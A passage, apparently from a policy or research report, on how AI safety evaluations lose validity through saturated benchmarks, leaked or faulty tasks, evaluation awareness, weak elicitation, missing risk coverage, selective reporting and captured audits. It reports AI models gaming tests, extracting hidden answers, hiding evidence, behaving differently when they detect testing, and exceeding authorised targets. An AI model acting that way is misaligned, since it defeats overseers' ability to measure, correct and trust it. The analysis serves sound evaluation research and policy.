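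How METR counted attempts that involved cheating mattered far more by June 2026, when its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced three incompatible figures. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and Sol did so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

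| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Those are reasonable grounds for a best guess, but they are weaker than a working test. OpenAI, the company under evaluation, supplied the scores, and relying on the trend assumes that the new model follows it, which is one of the things a test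 should check.

As models improve and a capability test saturates, the miss rate *m* falls towards zero, because dangerous models almost always exceed the threshold. But harmless models begin to exceed it too, so a safe model becomes less likely to pass. Eventually no model passes, and the test gives only the lower bound on ability that Bova and colleagues describe.

Tests of hacking ability also stopped measuring the risk. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, the security company Armadin concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that the public benchmarks were "totally saturated", as its agents had beaten every one of them within four weeks. Armadin sells its own testing service, so it has an interest in disparaging the free alternatives, but AI developers' own results are consistent with its conclusion. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship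 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

Testers can raise the ceiling with harder tasks, but the work required grows quickly. METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubling about every four months. At that rate, a suite meant to last two years needs tasks 64 times as long as those models can complete now. For a model that can complete 16-hour tasks, that means tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year for each person timed to set the human baseline.

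METR has tried to get around the problem by changing what it measures. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite contains much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. This result lowers one estimate of how close models are to automating AI research, and it suggests that people will have to keep writing the replacement tests themselves, at least for now. Open-ended tasks also tend to need human graders,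 who are slower than an automatic check and may disagree with each other.

### Leaked and broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source software. A model's solution counts as correct if it passes automated checks. OpenAI helped compile the set in 2024, and human programmers screened the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and declared that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, according to the page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

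That amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not examine the other 362 in the same way. A model that has memorised the official solutions can score points on the faulty problems that a capable model may lose if it has never seen those solutions. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory more than better programming. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set of the same kind. Switching to a newer public benchmark avoids leaks only for a while, because developers train their models on public code.

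Benchmarks for agents have similar faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Without that measure, a reader cannot tell whether a difference between models is real or just noise in the grading.

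Test flaws can raise or lower the miss rate. On a capability test, leaked answers and unearned points inflate scores, so safe models may look dangerous. Checks that reject correct work lower scores, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. On a behaviour test, a leak usually raises the miss rate, because a model that has practised refusing the test's 500 harmful requests will pass even if it would comply with others.

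Caban argues that such errors multiply. A test that loses 30% of the valid signal when someone writes the tasks, 20% when software imitates the users, and 25% when someone grades the answers keeps at most 42% of it (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and could not measure the grading loss for any of the five benchmark configurations examined. The calculation is mostly useful as a warning against checking one stage of a test and assuming the others are sound.

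Nobody sees these faults in the scores themselves. SWE-bench Verified produced plausible, steadily rising numbers until OpenAI looked at the problems one by one.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for political sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. Fortune (2025) reported that the model said it thought it was being tested and asked the evaluators to be honest about it. Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, measured this ability more systematically, using 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 datasets. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real use.

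A model's recognition that it is being tested makes the test less valid only if it changes the model's behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from an experiment that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed passages of written reasoning in which a model had noted that it might be in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the reasoning. But the effect was partial. Hobbhahn offers several possible reasons, including that removing the written words may not remove the recognition.

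In some tests, the tester plants text in the conversation as though the model had written it, then observes whether the model continues in the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, could identify planted text that went against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning that the text wasn't theirs. If a tester plants a misdeed and the model doesn't continue it, the model's good conduct may therefore be partly a reaction to the text being planted.

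The effect on the miss rate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a dangerous model recognises a test with probability *d* and always behaves well when it does. Suppose also that the test would otherwise have a miss rate of *m*₀. The miss rate is then

*m* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*m*₀.

If *m*₀ is 0.1, a recognition rate *d* of 0.35 raises the miss rate *m* to about 0.42, and a *d* of 0.9 raises it to 0.91. Better questions cannot bring *m* below *d*. As with any repeated test, adding scenarios helps much only if the model's chance of recognising one doesn't depend on whether it recognises the others.

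#### Who is asking

In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, an independent nonprofit lab, reported that models also adapt to the person they think they are talking to. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude had to predict how it would act in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

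The average shifts were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Claude was 14 points more suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, than of the average user. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but had the five largest overall effects.

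Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell on 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant on 16. Newer models generally mentioned the user less often in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Many evaluators read a model's reasoning to check whether it has recognised a test, and these results suggest that this check is becoming less useful.

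The study measured whether models recognise people, so it does not show that they cheat on safety tests. Zhong and colleagues say the effects were not obviously harmful in the situations they tried. The shifts also did not consistently make the developer's model look safer. Askell received more substantive help with borderline requests, so a test under Askell's name would have made the model look slightly less safe. The finding matters because many safety evaluations use invented people and companies, and would miss any behaviour that a model shows only to particular real users. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says of the problem: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

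METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating mildly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It had seen Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. On this view, a clean result from a more capable model could mean either that it behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks outsiders cannot determine which is true with tests before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

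### Weak elicitation

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, can matter. The benchmark places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% on a setup that kept its reasoning between moves. The model was the same in both cases, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

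ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a danger, but if it did and a regulator had set the threshold at 80%, the same model would have scored above it on one setup and below it on the other. The standard setup, which gave the lower score, is fairer for comparing companies because it treats every model alike. But a safety decision should use the higher score, because a skilled attacker would use whatever setup worked best. A developer can therefore choose a respected, standardised method and still understate the danger.

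Armadin's agents beat the cyber benchmarks with additional training and human expertise, so a developer that tested the same models without them would probably have reported lower scores. METR tries to limit such underestimates. It first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the agent software that suits it, and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. After the main runs, it checks whether the model was allowed to use enough text. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

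Cheating and faulty tasks can inflate a test score, but other errors in elicitation can only lower it, because testers can miss an ability that a model has but cannot elicit one that it lacks. Weak elicitation therefore lets more dangerous models pass and leaves the pass rate of safe models almost unchanged. A score can also become an underestimate after the test. If someone releases better agent software six months later, the model can do more in practice even though the developer has not changed it.

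The score alone doesn't show why a model reached 40%. The model may be unable to do better, it may have been able to reach 80% with better tools, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Only a more determined attempt by someone else to raise the score will reveal which.

### Risks that no test covers

A set of tests can also lose its validity when new risks appear. A developer may have chosen tests that covered everything its models could plausibly do, and then trained a model that can copy itself to another computer. The old tests still measure what they did before, but they don't cover this new danger.

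*Bench-2-CoP*, by researchers in Italy, measures how much of the European Union's code of practice the best-known public benchmarks cover. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that matter for severe risks. The researchers chose five benchmarks that might bear on these categories from those that five large developers cite in their public reports. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, because it was new and difficult. Together the six had 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned each question to the categories that question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model agreed well with human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

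| Category in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The three capabilities with no questions are the ones most closely linked to losing control of an AI system. When the researchers grouped the categories into broad risks, 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, fell under "loss of control". But 813 of those concerned a model's alignment with human values. Most of the 813 came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories, which a model can have without behaving ethically.

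The researchers built the collection in a way that exaggerates the gap. They left out programming benchmarks because they considered them largely unrelated to safety, but programming skill is central to automating AI research, so the zero in the last row is partly a result of that choice. Their survey of company reports lists SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but they did not include them in the final collection. The check against human experts is also weak evidence of Gemini's reliability on the rarest categories. Only 17 of the nearly 195,000 questions were on weapons, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none, and nobody knows how reliably Gemini would have spotted one.

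*Bench-2-CoP* also excludes confidential evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo, and says so. It therefore shows that a developer could not support a claim about loss of control with the public benchmarks that companies cite most often, however many questions it ran. It does not show that nobody tests for that risk. The zeros would probably hold up even with a fair amount of misclassification, and there is a simpler reason to believe them for everything except AI research. Multiple-choice and short-answer questions are a poor way to find out whether an agent would evade its supervisors.

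If no test covers a danger, models that pose it pass as often as models that don't, so a pass is no evidence of safety from that danger. The test results don't reveal this gap, but it is the easiest of the five faults to find. A reader can compare a list of the risks with a list of the tests, without access to the model, as long as there is enough detail to tell what each test measures.

### Visible and silent failure

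A saturated capability test fails obviously, because every new model exceeds the threshold and the developer must find another argument for releasing it. Failures caused by evaluation awareness, weak elicitation or missing coverage go unnoticed because dangerous models pass. The table applies an illustrative miss rate for each kind of failure to the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous.

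| Condition of the test | Miss rate (*m*) | Pass rate of safe models (*s*) | Models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.10 | 0.95 | 780 | 2.6% |
| Saturated capability test | 0.01 | 0.05 | 42 | 4.8% |
| Dangerous models recognise it 35% of the time | 0.415 | 0.95 | 843 | 9.8% |
| Weak elicitation hides half of the dangerous models | 0.55 | 0.95 | 870 | 12.6% |
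| No coverage of the danger | 0.95 | 0.95 | 950 | 20% |

When a test fails silently, the number of passes goes up as the test gets worse, so a regulator who counted passes would think the industry was becoming safer. A saturated capability test produces almost no passes, and whoever relies on it has to notice. A developer needs a pass, or at least an unremarkable score, to satisfy a testing duty without raising questions, which is a strong reason to expect hollow compliance to come mainly from silent failure.

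The capability cases support this so far. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench gave OpenAI no reassuring result to publish. OpenAI classified Astra as the first model to cross its Critical threshold for cyber risk and restricted the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. The score was probably not the main reason, since Astra had also found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's browser, during testing. But a test that Astra had maxed out was consistent with OpenAI's concern. METR published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not stand by them.

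Behaviour tests are an exception, because they saturate at the reassuring end. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better judgment, which may be right. But if the next three models also score 0%, the test will no longer distinguish a model that respects limits from one that has learned to recognise this kind of test. Nothing in the results will reveal this problem, and every developer that runs the test can still report a favourable score truthfully.

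A test with faulty tasks can fail silently at first and visibly later. SWE-bench Verified failed silently until OpenAI published its audit. Other silent failures can also become visible if someone has the time, access and motive to look.

Even when a test fails visibly, an honest outcome is not guaranteed. A developer whose every model sets off an alarm has reason to raise the threshold or retire the test, and models may pass the replacement because it measures less. Where the law requires only that a developer follow its own framework and publish a summary, as in California, the developer could also report the saturated score, explain that the test is out of date and release the model. The developer would then be complying with a test that no longer informs the decision, but at least the public could see that.

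When a test visibly fails, the public can also be left dependent on evidence that it cannot check. Anthropic has set a threshold for AI research, which its models would reach if they sped up its work enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

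METR compared the scores of successive Anthropic models, including three unreleased ones, on a composite index of many benchmarks, so it did not have to rely on any single test that had reached its ceiling. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and that the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. These estimates put Anthropic close to its threshold but do not settle which side of it the company is on. The August statement may have been right when Anthropic made it, since two of the three unreleased models finished training after July.

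METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. But the answer to Anthropic's own question largely depends on the 80% figure, which readers still cannot check.

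## Safety-washing and why weak tests keep being accepted

Critics of AI testing make three accusations, and people use "safety-washing" loosely for all of them. The first is that developers present gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. The second is selective reporting, in which developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish so that the model looks safe. The third is audit-washing, in which an outside check too weak to find anything lends credibility to an unsafe system. Each accusation needs different evidence, and a developer may be guilty of only one.

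### Ability presented as safety

If a safety score goes up whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can announce progress on safety without having worked on it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how many safety benchmarks have this flaw.

They first built a capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of the 12 results along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination. This one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results.

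They then ran the models on benchmarks that researchers use for safety, reversed scales where needed so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score. A correlation of 1 means both scores put the models in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
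|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
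| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general ability. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they also flattered users more and behaved worse in the games. The scores correlated with training compute in much the same way.

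Ren and colleagues judge whether a correlation is strong by comparing it with 0.68, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. That comparison is too favourable to their case, because a noisy benchmark usually correlates better with a composite score than with another noisy benchmark. A better comparison is the typical benchmark's correlation with the capability score. By their own figures, that score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks, so the typical correlation is about 0.84, the square root of 0.708. QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA have correlations close to or above 0.84, so in this sample they behave like ordinary tests of ability. Chatbot Arena's correlation is well below 0.84.

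The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy. Another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 on the same questions. They differ because the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. The Brier score is a fair way to compare two calibration methods on one model, but across models it mostly ranks accuracy.

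#### What the correlation does not prove

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues accept that a more capable model may be safer in some respects, such as having fewer random accidents. They object to developers taking credit for an improvement that a bigger model would have brought anyway. A regulator has less reason to care about credit, since a truthful model is equally truthful whatever made it so.

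A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good either, since random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero. And because the study compares different models, it cannot separate the effect of capability from that of safety training. Larger models may also have received more safety training.

The more serious problem for a regulator is that the models that did best on TruthfulQA also tended to have the most knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Suppose a developer could satisfy a testing duty with a test like TruthfulQA, and that 95% of dangerous models passed it but only 60% of safe ones did, because the dangerous models were more capable. In the earlier example, where one model in five is dangerous, a pass would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 28%.

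Ren and colleagues also suspect that some benchmarks became tests of capability over time. ANLI, a set of language puzzles that researchers wrote to fool the best models of its day, may once have measured something distinct. By 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82, although nobody had changed the puzzles. Ren and colleagues therefore want developers to reassess safety benchmarks regularly as training methods change.

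#### What later work found

Other researchers have adopted the approach. *Frontier Lag* (2026), for example, audits the gap between academic claims about AI ability and the evidence for them. Later studies support the general point but complicate some of the details.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's behaviour and decides whether each is unsafe. How closely R-Judge results tracked general knowledge depended on the measure used. The benchmark's headline measure, F1, correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Specificity, the share of harmless records a model correctly identifies, correlated at only 0.16.

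F1 has a worse defect, because a program that answers "unsafe" for every record scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program would score 0.69 without reading anything, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues evaluated.

Small samples also misled them. Across their first nine models, specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the pattern vanished across 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is better but still few, and all are now at least two years old.

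The finding that more ability can bring worse behaviour has held up better. Across 21 models, Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which classifies 40 agent benchmarks, reports preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, which fits the gap that Ren and colleagues found between knowing ethics and acting ethically. Such results should not be surprising. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may rightly count as less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 was not capable enough to help anyone design a weapon.

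### Selective reporting

Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

Choosing among results weakens the evidence even when every test is good and every published number is true. Suppose a developer has five independent tests, each with a miss rate of 0.1, and publishes one that its model passed. A dangerous model will pass at least one of the five 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and a safe model almost always will. If one model in five is dangerous, a reader who sees only that pass would put the chance of danger at 2.6%, but it is actually 9.3%. With ten tests to choose from, it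 is 14%. Real tests tend to share flaws, which makes the effect smaller, but the reader usually doesn't know how many tests the developer ran.

Different safety benchmarks can also give very different results for the same model. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. Mistral Large tied for last on AgentHarm but resisted 81% of attacks on InjecAgent, compared with 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its material. The makers of both models could therefore truthfully publish a flattering result. Wang and colleagues stress that the disagreement does not make any of the benchmarks invalid, since they test different behaviours, but it is a mistake to treat any one of them as a measure of safety in general.

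No rule determines which benchmark a developer should use. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that because experts disagree about which evaluations suit which purpose, companies can choose them strategically, and the evaluations lose their force.

All this shows that developers could report selectively, not that any of them has hidden a failed safety test. Outsiders would struggle to find out if one had. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, described transparency as "quite poor overall right now" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Companies' reports on new models often mention evaluation results but give few details about how testers reached them.

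### Audits that lend credibility

An audit can do harm that a developer's own test cannot, because people trust it more. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares AI auditing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Without a rating, investors might have examined the bonds more carefully.

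California has tried to protect the independence of auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent audits and a state register of auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, argued that the public cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* reports that auditors may not evaluate systems they helped to build, and that an audited company may not hire them for 12 months after the audit.

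These rules cover conflicts of interest but not whether the auditor's tests still work, and a meaningless result would be more persuasive coming from an auditor who is clearly honest. The same weakness can affect any compulsory audit, including New York City's audits of hiring software. Milad Pira, who teaches at California State University, Bakersfield, told KERO that businesses should run their own checks rather than trust an AI system just because it comes with an independent audit, since a tool that works well elsewhere may treat local people unfairly.

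### Why empty results survive

The three accusations concern the people who produce weak results and don't explain why the people who receive those results accept them. Sociologists have studied similar behaviour in organisations since the 1970s.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to, whether or not the structures help with the work. A school or hospital with the proper departments and procedures looks legitimate, which brings it money and helps it avoid awkward questions. When the procedures get in the way, staff keep them formally in place but quietly work around them. Everyone involved then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap.

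Michael Power made a related argument about inspection itself in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the spread of auditing in Britain. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls rather than the work the system is supposed to control. This approach produces clear records and reassures outsiders. When an audited organisation fails, people tend to demand more auditing, so failures seldom discredit the practice.

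Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but said little about what an employer had to do to comply, so employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, some of which changed little. Edelman found that judges came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of compliance, and in this way employers helped decide what the law meant.

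Of the three, Edelman's account fits AI testing best. If a law leaves companies to decide what counts as adequate testing, a regulator who looks to industry practice for the legal standard will approve whatever the industry does. Meyer and Rowan's account fits breaches of a testing duty better than it fits hollow compliance.

Empty compliance is not inevitable. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which Abdu and Jacobs cite, studied American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with pollution law. The sites were more likely to keep the promise where regulators watched them closely.

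#### What each party wants

Developers want to pass tests because passing clears the way for release and reassures customers. Ren and colleagues think companies are especially likely to present a model's ability as safety when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. Legislators impose testing duties under the same conditions.

People disagree about whether a legal duty to test helps. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test for show and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations that assess a system only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum. Both could be right, since a legal requirement forces careless developers to run some test but also lets careful ones see how little testing would satisfy the law.

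Replacing a weak test is also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To do that responsibly, his team would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, buying 50 flaws for a benchmark would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not counting the work of writing scoring rules.

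Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. This suggests that money is only part of the problem. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. This would address the problem with fees,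 but a company could still refuse access to a critic.

A panel that Newsom appointed went further in November 2026. It recommended that California license auditors and consider letting state officials assign them to companies, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. Suitable auditors would be hard to find, because the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide and most people with the necessary skills have worked alongside the developers at some point.

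Testers also have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had, NPR reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Some must share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, according to Axios.

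Haste also weakens elicitation, so a short testing deadline makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. The developer that sets the deadline benefits even if nobody intends to distort the results.

Regulators want findings they can defend, and a score that both the developer and an outside evaluator recognise is easier to justify in court or before a legislature than an official's opinion that the score means little. Regulators who reject a weak test may also have nothing to replace it with. Politicians have a similar incentive to accept weak tests, because voters can much more easily see that a government requires tests than whether the tests work. In a spring 2026 survey, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models.

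There are also good reasons to accept imperfect evidence. Stosz considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Someone who has to decide this week can reasonably use weak evidence if there is nothing better. The mistake is treating it as strong evidence, and few of the people involved gain by pointing that out. Some do so anyway, as when SecureBio published the terms it had worked under and METR declined to stand behind its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

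### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan that might change these incentives. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic committed to the plan, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access.

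The proposal would make hollow tests easier to detect, because evaluators who work inside a company can find out whether test questions leaked into the training data, how hard the staff tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the company's own researchers still believe in a test. An outsider with four days and a shared connection can learn almost none of this.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also objects that auditors with a desk at the company who go to staff drinks become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe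 for cultural capture".

Chiodo's two points are in tension, since auditors who spend time with staff will learn more but may grow fond of them. Neither Chiodo nor Edwards offers evidence of how much capture to expect in AI companies. Rotating the evaluators and restricting their later employment could limit capture, though rotated evaluators would lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile.

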